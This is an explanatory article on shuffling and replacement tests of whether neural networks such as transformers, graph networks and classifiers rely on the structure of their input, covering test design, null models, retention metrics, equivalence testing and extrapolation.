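# Shuffling and Replacement Tests of Whether Neural Networks Use Their Structured Input

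## What does it mean for a network to use its structured input?

In a shuffling test, researchers scramble the arrangement of a neural network's input, leave its parts unchanged, and measure how much performance falls. The drop is often very small. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they randomly reordered the encoded pieces of each picture inside the model, its accuracy on the VQAv2 benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.35%. In a replacement test, researchers replace the real arrangement, such as the links between the nodes of a graph, with a random one.

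Engineers design most neural networks around some arrangement of the input, such as the order of words or the layout of an image. Shuffling and replacement tests check whether a network relies on the arrangement it was designed for. Their results are easy to misread, partly because "the network uses word order" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### How networks receive structure

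A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones, and a trained network is the function with its weights fixed at their final values. The input usually comes in pieces. In a language model, each piece is a token (a word or part of a word), which the network turns into a vector (a list of numbers). Many image models cut the picture into square patches and treat those as tokens. The pieces are the *content* of the input, and their order, position or connections are its *structure*.

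The simplest design, the fully connected network, has a separate weight for every link between an input number and a unit of the next layer. It takes in an image as one long list of pixel values, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Because each position in the list has its own weights, the network can learn that arrangement matters, but it has to learn everything about the arrangement from examples. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of computing a solar system's centre of mass from a list of its planets. The order of the list doesn't affect the answer, but a fully connected network that has learned the answer for one of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight planets may get it wrong for another.

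Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every location. Each output is a weighted sum over a pixel and its neighbours. A neighbour's weight depends on whether it lies above, below or to the side of the pixel, so the sum depends on how the pixels are arranged. Convolution also works on text, but *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) notes that it captures relative positions only within the width of the kernel.

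A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and computes a new state from the previous state and the current token, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. For "dog bites man" the final state is $g(g(g(h_0, \text{dog}), \text{bites}), \text{man})$, so the nesting follows the word order. The trained network may still not preserve that order. If training produces a $g$ that adds a fixed vector for each word to the state, the final state is a sum that is the same for any order of the words.

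The transformer has neither of these devices. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it on attention: each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with the weights coming from a score for every pair. In the notation of Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, the score without any position signal is

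$$L_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, E(t_i)\, M\, E(t_j)^\top ,$$

where $E(t_i)$ is the vector of the token at place $i$, $M$ is a learned matrix and $d_k$ is a constant that sets the scale. The places $i$ and $j$ serve only as labels. The weight of "bites" in the average for "dog" is therefore the same in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", and "dog" comes out with the same vector both times.

Position embeddings fix this. In the original scheme, the network adds to each token's embedding $E(t_i)$ a vector $p_i$ that depends only on the token's position, so the score compares $E(t_i) + p_i$ with $E(t_j) + p_j$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes position embeddings as "an additional input associated with each token", so the words and their order can be thought of as separate inputs. Vaswani and colleagues built the vectors from sines and cosines of different frequencies,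 and found that learned vectors did about equally well. Current language models mostly use rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors in the score by an angle proportional to position, so that the distance between two tokens affects their score.

### Permutation invariance

A function is *permutation invariant* if reordering its inputs never changes its output: $f(x_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, x_{\pi(n)}) = f(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ for every reordering $\pi$. A network with one output per token can instead be *permutation equivariant*, meaning that reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) write this as $f(PX) = Pf(X)$ in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*. Averaging the outputs of an equivariant network gives an invariant result.

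Cirrincione proves that a transformer with no positional signal is equivariant, and concludes that it cannot solve any task on which order matters. The proof assumes that every token can attend to every other, as in the early language model BERT. Generative models such as GPT-2 instead apply a causal mask, which restricts each token's average to itself and the tokens before it. In a three-word sentence, "dog" averages over one word if it comes first and three if it comes last, so the mask alone breaks the equivariance. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the first attention layer of a masked model can reconstruct positions perfectly without position embeddings.

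Although a model without position embeddings could represent position, it did not learn to do so easily. Gelberg and colleagues trained one model with rotary embeddings and one without any, on 16 billion tokens each, and the model without them did worse throughout training. They attribute this to the model's initial state, in which all token vectors are nearly alike, so attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens and the training signal for favouring particular positions is weak.

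Some networks are invariant on purpose. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, wanted models for inputs that have no arrangement, such as the galaxies in a cluster. They proved that, for elements drawn from a countable collection, a function is permutation invariant exactly when it has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big),$$

which means: transform each element separately, add up the results, transform the total. Addition discards the order, and no choice of $\rho$ and $\phi$ brings it back. On a suitable task this is an advantage. Zaheer and colleagues trained models to add up lists of at most ten digits and tested them on lists of up to a hundred, and the set model generalised much better than recurrent networks did.

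Graph neural networks need a little more care, because their structure is a set of edges between nodes, such as the bonds between the atoms of a molecule. At each layer every node receives "messages" from the nodes that share an edge with it. In the form that Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, study, a layer replaces the vector $h_i$ of node $i$ by a new vector

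$$h_i' = \sigma\big(W_1 h_i + W_2 m_i + b\big), \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j ,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the node's neighbours, $m_i$ is the sum of their messages, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and each layer learns its own $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$. The edges appear only in $N(i)$. If training sets $W_2$ to zero in every layer, the network ignores the graph and becomes a function of the set of nodes. (Some designs use a single matrix for both jobs and so do not have this way out.) Renumbering the nodes makes no difference to a graph network, but that is not blindness to structure, since the edges move along with the nodes they join.

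### Four claims about use

Let $C$ be the content of an input, $S$ its structure and $Y$ the correct label. A network with weights $w$ computes a prediction $f_w(C, S)$. For a sentence, $C$ is the collection of words, counting repeats, and $S$ is their order.

An architecture has the *capacity* to use $S$ if, for some setting of $w$, two arrangements of the same content give different outputs: $f_w(C, S) \neq f_w(C, S')$. One can determine mathematically whether an architecture has this capacity, without training anything.

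A trained model has *learned use* of $S$ if, with $w$ fixed at its trained values, the outputs on realistic inputs change when $S$ changes. Learned use comes in degrees. The recurrent network whose $g$ merely adds has the capacity to use $S$ but no learned use of it.

*Usefulness* means that the dependence makes the model more accurate. It requires learned use, which in turn requires capacity. But a model can have capacity without learned use, or learned use without usefulness.

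*Need* concerns the task and the data, with no particular model in view. The task needs structure if nobody could predict $Y$ as well from $C$ alone. Information theory expresses this as the information that $S$ carries about $Y$ once $C$ is known,

$$I(Y; S \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, S),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. The condition on $C$ matters. Word order in English is a good guide to who did something, but in "the dog chewed the bone" the words give that away already, and order is redundant.

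This quantity assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, which no network has. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, illustrate the trouble with encryption: an encrypted sentence contains all the information of the original, but a model can do much less with it. They therefore work with *usable* information, which replaces each $H$ by the lowest uncertainty that any model in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach:

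$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to Y \mid C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C, S).$$

A task may then need structure for one family of models and not for a stronger one.

Two sentences, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", are enough to distinguish the four claims. Suppose a test set contains both equally often. In one task the model has to name the topic, and the right label is "animals" for both. In the other it has to name the biter.

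| Claim | Naming the topic | Naming the biter |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A transformer with position embeddings has it; a Deep Sets model does not | The same, since capacity does not depend on the task |
| Learned use | Possible: the model may give "animals" a probability of 90% for one sentence and 70% for the other | Present if the answer changes when the nouns trade places |
| Usefulness | None to be had: a model that ignores order can be right both times | Present if the changed answers are correct; a model that always picks the second noun has learned use and scores 0% |
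| Need | 0 bits | 1 bit; content alone gives 50% accuracy |

Real text is not balanced like this. If the dog does the biting in 99 out of 100 sentences with these three words, the words alone leave only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. A model that ignores order is then right 99% of the time, and order is needed only for the remaining 1% of sentences.

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took verbs with their subjects and objects from natural sentences, removed the word order and grammatical endings, and asked speakers which noun was the doer. The speakers were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian, so word order or case marking is necessary in at most 10–15% of such clauses. This estimate applies only to identifying who did what in clauses without pronouns, not to the redundancy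 of grammar in general.

An average over natural sentences can therefore hide a real dependence. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained small classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the vectors that BERT and GPT-2 compute for nouns. On sentences like "the chef chopped the onion", the classifiers did well at every layer, including the lowest, where the vectors mostly reflect the word itself. They then swapped the nouns to get "the onion chopped the chef", and in the higher layers the classifiers got these sentences right too. Both versions contain the same words, so the classifiers' different answers must come from word order. This is evidence about the models' internal vectors, whereas learned use as defined above is about outputs, but it does show that the models don't discard word order while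 processing the sentence.

### Why good accuracy is not enough

A 99% benchmark score does not by itself show that a network designed for word order uses it. In the biting example, a Deep Sets model also scores 99%, though it cannot represent order. The score is therefore compatible with the absence of capacity, learned use, and usefulness. It would be evidence for all three only if it exceeded the best score any predictor could achieve from content alone, and benchmarks seldom include that figure.

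The information a model gains from word order can be small. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much information BERT could use in SNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they shuffled the tokens, the averages for the three labels fell from 1.19 to 1.13 bits, from 1.06 to 0.98 and from 1.31 to 1.22. A model could therefore do very well on SNLI while making almost no use of word order.

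A network can reach high accuracy even when relying on its structured input makes it less accurate. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues built a task in which the label depends only on the sum of the node features, and added random edges that carry no information. (Molar mass is a natural example of such a label, since it depends on which atoms a molecule contains and not on how they bond.) The same graph network reached 97.5% accuracy when trained without the edges and 94.5% when trained with them, though 94.5% by itself would suggest that the graph had helped. The network given edges could have represented the better solution by setting $W_2$ to zero, but training did not find it. Accuracy also changed when they changed only the kind of random graph, which is direct evidence that the network learned to use the edges although the task didn't require them.

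The tests discussed here differ from the "sanity checks" in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which randomise a model's weights or its training labels and leave the structure of the input as it is. Those checks also have a different purpose, which is to test whether a method for explaining a model, such as one that maps the pixels that mattered, responds to what the model has learned.

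## How is a shuffling or replacement test carried out?

Shuffling tests descend from permutation importance, a way of measuring how much a trained model relies on one of its input variables. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced it for models that predict by a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Breiman took the examples a tree had not seen, randomly shuffled one variable's values among them, ran them through the tree again and recorded how much the forest's error rose. One forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues, and shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled its error rate.

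Breiman also trained new forests on selected variables as a check. A forest trained on only the fourth vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 votes. In a diabetes dataset, the eighth variable had looked like the second most important, but adding it to the most important one lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information. A trained model can therefore rely on a variable even when a new model trained without it would be almost as accurate.

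Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the importance of variable $j$ as

$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \Big],$$

where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is example $i$ with its $j$-th value taken from a randomly chosen example. A test of structure puts the structure $S$ in the place of variable $j$. It also allows something that Breiman's method does not. A single number has no parts to reorder, but a researcher can scramble a sentence without borrowing anything from other sentences.

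### The procedure

The researcher must first define the structure and make sure that the intervention disrupts it. For example, if someone shuffles a transformer's token vectors after the network has added the position embeddings, each vector still encodes its word's original position, and a model like BERT makes the same prediction as before. The model would seem robust to shuffling even though the shuffle left the word-order information intact.

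The next step is to choose what the shuffle should preserve. Reordering every word of a novel destroys the grammar, the local topics and the plot. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) instead shuffled blocks of four sentences in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, which left the sentences readable but broke up the story, to test whether language models need the story to judge which of two passages came first. For DNA, Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, recommend a shuffle that preserves how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs. If a classifier scores the shuffled sequences as highly as the originals, it can do the task from those local counts.

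A test can also destroy the structure in steps. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) reports on models trained with 10% of a network's edges rewired, then 20%, and so on up to a fully random network. Performance dropped as the percentage rose. That trend is harder to attribute to one unlucky draw than a drop in a single comparison would be.

The result of a test depends partly on which shuffles are drawn, because some change little. "Dog bites man" has six possible orders, including the original, and "dog" comes before "man" in three of them. A model that always names the first noun as the biter will therefore still be right half the time on shuffled sentences. Researchers average over many shuffles to reduce this noise, but more shuffles do not make up for a small test set. Tests that involve retraining also vary because two training runs on the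 same data give different models. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 100 runs for each version of a graph dataset. A good report gives an uncertainty range that covers all the sources of variation that apply.

The scores also need to be compared with those of other models. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) sets out these comparisons for a graph network that predicts the next day's electricity demand at many places. Unlike a collection of separate models, one per place, the network uses the same weights everywhere and takes in data from neighbouring places. If it were compared only with separate models, any gain from sharing weights would be wrongly attributed to the graph. Campagne and colleagues therefore also compared it with one shared model that receives no data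 from neighbours, and with the same graph network without its edges. On 500 low-voltage feeders (local supply lines) in Britain, sharing the weights explained about two thirds of the network's advantage over separate models trained with regularisation, a standard guard against fitting noise. The edges added a smaller gain, at least half of which disappeared when the researchers rewired the graph.

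A strong baseline shows what information is enough to do the task, but not how the network does it. In *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026), a simple regression used only the number of nodes, the number of edges and five summaries of how many connections the nodes have. It predicted the target better than the graph networks did, but the networks may still have computed their answers in some other way.

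Finally, the researcher needs a positive control, a task that can't be solved without the structure. If a model has solved this task and shuffling doesn't lower its performance, the shuffle isn't removing the structure.

### The main designs

The same structure can be destroyed or altered in several ways, and the results bear on different questions.

| Design | What the researcher does | Question |
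|---|---|---|
| Test-time shuffle | Scrambles the structure only when evaluating a trained model | Does this model's performance depend on the structure? |
| Retrained shuffle | Scrambles the training data too and trains a new model | How well can this kind of model do without the structure? |
| Fixed permutation | Applies one rearrangement to every example, in training and evaluation | Does the architecture benefit from the usual arrangement, or would any consistent one do? |
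| Removal | Deletes the edges, position embeddings or other carrier of structure | What does having the structure add to having none? |
| Another example's structure | Combines the content of one input with the structure of another | Must the structure belong to this input, or need it only look realistic? |
| Matched noise | Substitutes random values with the same scale and distribution | Does the model use the information, or only need values in a familiar range? |
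| Injection of correct structure | Replaces a predicted or faulty structure with the true one | Could the model make use of better structure? |

A test-time shuffle takes little compute and tests what the model has learned to use, since its weights stay the same. However, the model may fail on scrambled inputs merely because it was never trained on any, a problem known as extrapolation. Retraining avoids this, but the new model may work quite differently from the old one, so the result is evidence about whether models of that kind need the shuffled information, not about whether the original model uses it. Hooker and Mentch show that the two tests can give very different results, using data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked as an important variable when they permuted it only at evaluation, but as quite unimportant when they permuted it and retrained, presumably because the new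 model could get much the same information from other variables, such as the season.

A fixed permutation rearranges every input by the same rule, so it loses no information. Suppose a researcher permutes the pixels of every image in a dataset this way. A fully connected network trained on these images should do as well as before, because it has no built-in assumption about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network would probably do worse, because its small kernels now cover pixels from unrelated parts of the picture. Such a drop is evidence that the architecture's built-in assumptions suit the original data. The permuted images still contain the layout in a recoded form, so the fully connected network's steady score doesn't show that the task can be done without it.

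A model may respond even to a blank input, so removal is less straightforward than it seems. Han and Kim masked whole DNA sequences in classifiers that detect where particular proteins bind. For the protein MAX, the average score fell to 0.032, as one would hope. For the protein CTCF it was 0.596, so on average the classifier still reported a binding site in a fully masked sequence. When they masked the CTCF sequences gradually, the score had risen from 0.676 to 0.767 by the time a quarter of the letters were gone. Retraining a model without the structure avoids this problem but creates another, because the new model may also have fewer inputs or weights. For this reason, Hooker and Mentch see an advantage in permuting a variable before retraining rather than dropping it.

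Replacement keeps the input complete. A structure taken from another example has realistic properties, but it must fit the content. An ordering of eight words can't be applied to a five-word sentence. Noise must likewise be matched to the input it replaces. In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) combine several replacements in a Token Replacement Test. In one of their models, plain noise ruined accuracy while matched noise barely changed it. If they had used only plain noise, they would have concluded that the model depended on information it hardly used.

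If a model normally works from an imperfect structure, such as a parse tree predicted by another program, the researcher can replace it with the correct one. Higher accuracy is then good evidence that the model can use the structure. If accuracy stays the same, either the model ignores the structure or the imperfect version was already good enough, so the researcher also needs to know how inaccurate the original structure was.

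### The choice of null model

A researcher can randomize the input in many ways, and the conclusion depends on which one they choose. For example, a graph network that has to find the influential accounts in a social network might learn only to count each account's connections. One null model draws the same number of edges between uniformly random pairs of accounts. Every account then has roughly the average number of connections, so the network's accuracy falls sharply.

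Degree-preserving rewiring gives nodes new partners but keeps each node's number of connections (its degree). *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which repeatedly picks two edges $\{u,v\}$ and $\{x,y\}$ and replaces them with $\{u,y\}$ and $\{x,v\}$, unless this would link a node to itself or duplicate an edge. The accuracy of the counting network does not change under this second test, because the network uses only the degrees. Someone who had run only the first test might wrongly conclude that the network uses the pattern of friendships, and someone who had run only the second that it ignores the graph.

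Comparisons of this kind are older than neural networks. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces them to Ronald Fisher's work on randomisation in statistics. It also describes a 1938 study in which Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings asked 26 children to name three preferred dining partners each, then compared the result with seven networks they had randomised by hand, keeping three choices per child. The paper notes that researchers now usually avoid uniform random edges, because almost any real network looks highly structured beside them. For example, *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports a small difference in activity between a fly's brain wiring and random edges, which disappeared when the wiring was compared with a degree-preserving rewiring instead. However, the rewiring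 made about one swap for every six edges, which left at least two thirds of the original edges in place.

With many random graphs, the researcher can also compute a p-value. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* defines it as the proportion of randomised networks on which the measured quantity is more extreme than on the real one. The same works for accuracy. If a model trained on the real graph beats all of 99 models trained on rewired ones, the p-value is about 0.01. (The usual convention counts the real graph as one of the hundred.)

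### Measuring the effect

Let $A$ be the accuracy with the real structure, $A'$ the accuracy after the intervention and $c$ the accuracy of guessing. The *accuracy drop* is $A - A'$, in percentage points. Two kinds of retention express the result as a share:

$$R_{\text{raw}} = \frac{A'}{A}, \qquad R_{\text{chance}} = \frac{A' - c}{A - c}.$$

Raw retention, the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps after the input is changed, can make weak models look more robust than they are. A model that only guesses keeps 100% of its accuracy whatever happens to the input. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 51 benchmarks of questions about videos, models kept a median 96% of their accuracy when the frames were out of order. On questions with four options, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, 96% retention could mean a fall from 60% to 57.6%, which keeps 93% of the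 accuracy above chance, or a fall from 30% to 28.8%, which keeps only 76%.

The chance score $c$ can be higher than one divided by the number of options, since a model can beat that by always picking the most common answer. It can also differ between tasks that look alike. Han and Kim measured how well explanations of DNA classifiers overlap with known binding sites, and found that the overlap expected by chance varied 3.6-fold across 268 proteins. They rescale each score $s$ to $(s - c)/(1 - c)$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. $R_{\text{chance}}$ is the rescaled score after an intervention divided by the rescaled score before it.

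Accuracy can also stay the same while the individual answers change. The *flip rate* measures this directly. In *IJev* (2026), which concerns the order of answer options, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}'_i\right],$$

the share of items on which the model's top choice $\hat{y}_i$ differs from its top choice $\hat{y}'_i$ after one shuffle. Song and colleagues put the answer options of multiple-choice questions in eight different orders. On a typical benchmark the accuracy of the model Qwen3-VL-8B varied by 5%, but its selected answer changed on 37% of the items. If a model's answers involve randomness, some of them will change even without a shuffle, so the flip rate needs comparing with that of two runs on the intact input.

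### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each. A model can answer 90 of them from content, and the other 10 need order. Shuffling has these effects:

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Raw retention | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 that content can answer | 84 | 84 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 that need order | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 0% |
| All 100 | 92 | 89 | 96.7% | 92.9% |

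On the questions that need order, shuffling lowers the model's score from 8 out of 10 to 5 out of 10, which is chance. The bottom row hides this drop and makes the model look as if it hardly uses order. Correcting the total for chance barely helps. The model still retains $(89 - 50)/(92 - 50) = 39/42$ of its score above chance, because most of that score comes from questions that don't need order.

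The remedy is to report the two groups separately. If nobody knows which questions need order, a structure-blind baseline can partly correct the problem. A model that never sees order but is equally good with content would get about $84 + 5 = 89$ questions right. Replacing chance with 89 in the formula gives a retention of $(89 - 89)/(92 - 89) = 0$. This ratio is very unstable when the two models score so close together, so estimating it well would take a much larger test.

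The flip rate adds a little more information. If the model's answers to the 10 order questions become random guesses between two options, about half of them change. Four right answers become wrong and one wrong answer becomes right, for the net loss of three. On the other 90 questions, any number of changes could cancel out in the total.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

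McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the five answers that changed in this example. A split of four to one gives a p-value of 0.375, so the difference is not significant. Even if all five had changed from right to wrong, the p-value would have been 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. With so few changed answers, the test could not have given a significant result, so the lack of one is not evidence that order doesn't matter.

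Papers often report that shuffling made no statistically significant difference. In the study of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, for example, this is the evidence that the two language models did about as well on the shuffled book as on the intact one. Such a result is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect too small for the test to detect, so the reader needs to know how large a drop the test could have missed.

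Equivalence testing checks whether a change is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter, $m$, and then running two one-sided tests, one to reject a change of $-m$ or lower and the other to reject a change of $+m$ or higher. If both tests reject, the researcher can call the results equivalent within that margin. In practice, this means checking that a 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. In the 100-question example, the interval runs from about −6.6 to +0.6 points, so with a margin of 2 points the test is too small to establish either a difference or equivalence.

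Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for how many items are enough. It comes from comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy of it, but it fits any comparison of two sets of answers to the same questions. For the usual 5% tests and an 80% chance of success,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d ,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of items that one version gets right and the other wrong. With $p_d = 5\%$ and a margin of 2 points, the answer is 773 items, and halving the margin quadruples it. These are minimum figures, since the formula assumes that the true difference is zero. Changes in both directions make the problem worse. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but they disagreed on which ones they got right in 17.7% of cases, and certifying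 equivalence within 2 points would have taken 2,730 questions.

The choice of margin can decide the outcome. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares five designs of a language model in pairs. With a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, 5 of the 10 pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 did. If the margin is wide, a difference can be statistically significant and still count as equivalence. In *NOLLI* (2026), a comparison of English and Korean puzzles, four models showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points, all inside a margin of 10. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can therefore largely choose the result.

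For shuffling tests, the margin must also suit the test set. In the worked example, losing all use of order lowers the score by only 3 points. If the margin were 5 points, a larger test set with the same mix of items would correctly show that the two scores are equivalent, even though the model had lost every benefit of order. The researcher should either set the margin well below what the structure could contribute to the score or apply it only to the items that need the structure.

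*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) combines an equivalence test with a positive control to test an evaluation method rather than a network. Professional translators scored machine-translated documents, some produced by a single system and others stitched together from the sentences or paragraphs of several. The average scores were 86.1 and 86.9 out of 100, equivalent within the 3-point margin that Kim and colleagues had set beforehand. To check that the stitching was noticeable, they also showed raters matched passages and asked which read like the work of one consistent translator. The raters picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time, so people could perceive the disruption even though the scoring method failed to record it.

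## What can be concluded when accuracy falls, and when it does not?

A toy classifier has two inputs, $c$ for content and $s$ for structure. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, and the two are always equal in the data. The correct label is $c$. The classifier computes a score $w_c c + w_s s$ and outputs its sign. Because $c = s$ in every example, the score is $(w_c + w_s)c$. Any pair of weights with a positive sum gets every answer right, so perfect accuracy does not show how the weight is divided between the two inputs.

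Shuffling $s$ among the examples makes $s$ differ from $c$ in about half of them. In those examples the score becomes $(w_c - w_s)c$, which has the wrong sign if $w_s$ is larger than $w_c$.

| Weights $(w_c, w_s)$ | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, $s$ shuffled | Accuracy, $s$ set to 0 | Average change in score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
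| (0.4, 0.6) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 100% | 50% | 50% (guessing) | 1 |

The classifier with weights (0.6, 0.4) uses $s$, but its accuracy doesn't fall when $s$ is wrong, because the score shrinks from 1 to 0.2 and keeps its sign. A model can therefore use the structure even if its accuracy holds steady. It can also fall to chance without relying on structure alone, as the classifier with weights (0.4, 0.6) does when it falls to 50% despite giving 40% of its weight to content.

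If a new classifier is trained on data with $s$ already shuffled, $s$ is only noise, but the classifier can still reach 100% accuracy from $c$. The same is true if $c$ is shuffled instead, because the classifier can use $s$. The two inputs are redundant, so a new classifier needs only one of them intact.

*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026) cautions that shuffling one of two closely related inputs may barely hurt a model, because the model can get similar information from the other. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that the damage need not vanish even as the two inputs become perfectly correlated, because shuffling also breaks the relation between them. The weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) show that both can happen.

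### Measuring the scores as well as the answers

Measuring how much the model's scores change can reveal hidden use. The flip rate is not enough, since the classifier with weights (0.6, 0.4) gives the same answers before and after. But if a logistic function turns its scores into probabilities, its confidence in the right answer drops from 73% to 55% whenever $s$ is wrong.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss an index of this kind. In the notation used here, it is

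$$\tau' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(C, S') - f(C, S)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $S'$ is the shuffled structure. The index is zero if and only if the model's output does not depend on the shuffled input. For the toy classifiers it equals $w_s^2$, so it is 0.16 for the weights (0.6, 0.4). It also needs no correct labels. Because it measures learned use and not usefulness, it complements accuracy and can't replace it.

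A fall in accuracy can also be larger than the loss of information alone would cause. The column for $s$ set to 0 shows that the classifier with weights (0.4, 0.6) can do without $s$. It fails after shuffling only because half the values of $s$ are now false. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) illustrates the difference between missing and false information with a classifier that has to tell two inputs apart. If it loses the information that separates them, it should give each label a probability of 50%. If it receives the information belonging to the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of 100%. Shuffling a sentence is closer to the second case, because the model still receives an order, but a wrong one.

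### The extrapolation objection

Half of the shuffled examples in the toy dataset combine values of $c$ and $s$ that never occurred together in training. A weighted sum extends to these combinations in an obvious way, but a more flexible model could give any answer on them. Suppose a model answers correctly when the inputs agree and always answers +1 when they differ. Shuffling lowers its accuracy to 75%, and the drop comes entirely from its answers to combinations that never arise in practice.

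In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) raise this objection to shuffling the inputs of trained models in general. For example, if a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men. The model has to extrapolate to these records, and its errors on them may have little to do with how it treats real patients.

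They tested the objection on simulated data where the right answer was known. The target was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples at a time, then ranked the inputs by how much shuffling each one increased the error. When all the inputs were independent, the ranking was correct for all three kinds of model.

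They then gave two of the inputs with weight 1 a correlation of 0.9. Forests and neural networks now ranked these two above the other inputs with weight 1, and frequently above the input with weight 1.2. The linear models still ranked everything correctly, because the true relationship continued in a straight line beyond the data. The error therefore required both correlation and a flexible model. In a variant of the experiment, more training data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

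A smaller simulation showed how this happens. The target depended only on $x_1$, but a second input, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The training examples lay close to a diagonal line, while the shuffled examples filled the whole square. In the corners without training examples, each tree in a forest used the value it had learned at one end of the diagonal or the other, so $x_2$ affected the forest's prediction. The predictions of neural networks trained on such data varied widely from one network to another in the same corners.

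How much this objection matters depends on the question. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the relationship in the data, and they distinguish this from a "model audit", which summarises how one fixed model behaves. For an audit, a reaction to $x_2$ in the corners counts because it is part of the model's behaviour. But learned use, as defined earlier, concerns realistic inputs, and few scrambled sentences or randomly rewired molecules are realistic, so the objection applies to tests of structure too. A large fall in accuracy is good evidence that the model responds to the disruption, but weaker evidence that it relies on the structure when the input is normal.

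### Detecting and avoiding extrapolation

In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) test whether shuffling an input makes a random forest extrapolate. Each tree bases its prediction for a new example on the training examples in the same final group, or leaf. Foote and Krizanc measure the average distance between the example with the shuffled input and those training examples. They also add a random input that is independent of everything else and measure the distances when that input is shuffled. If shuffling the input of interest leads to larger distances than shuffling the random one, the forest is probably extrapolating.

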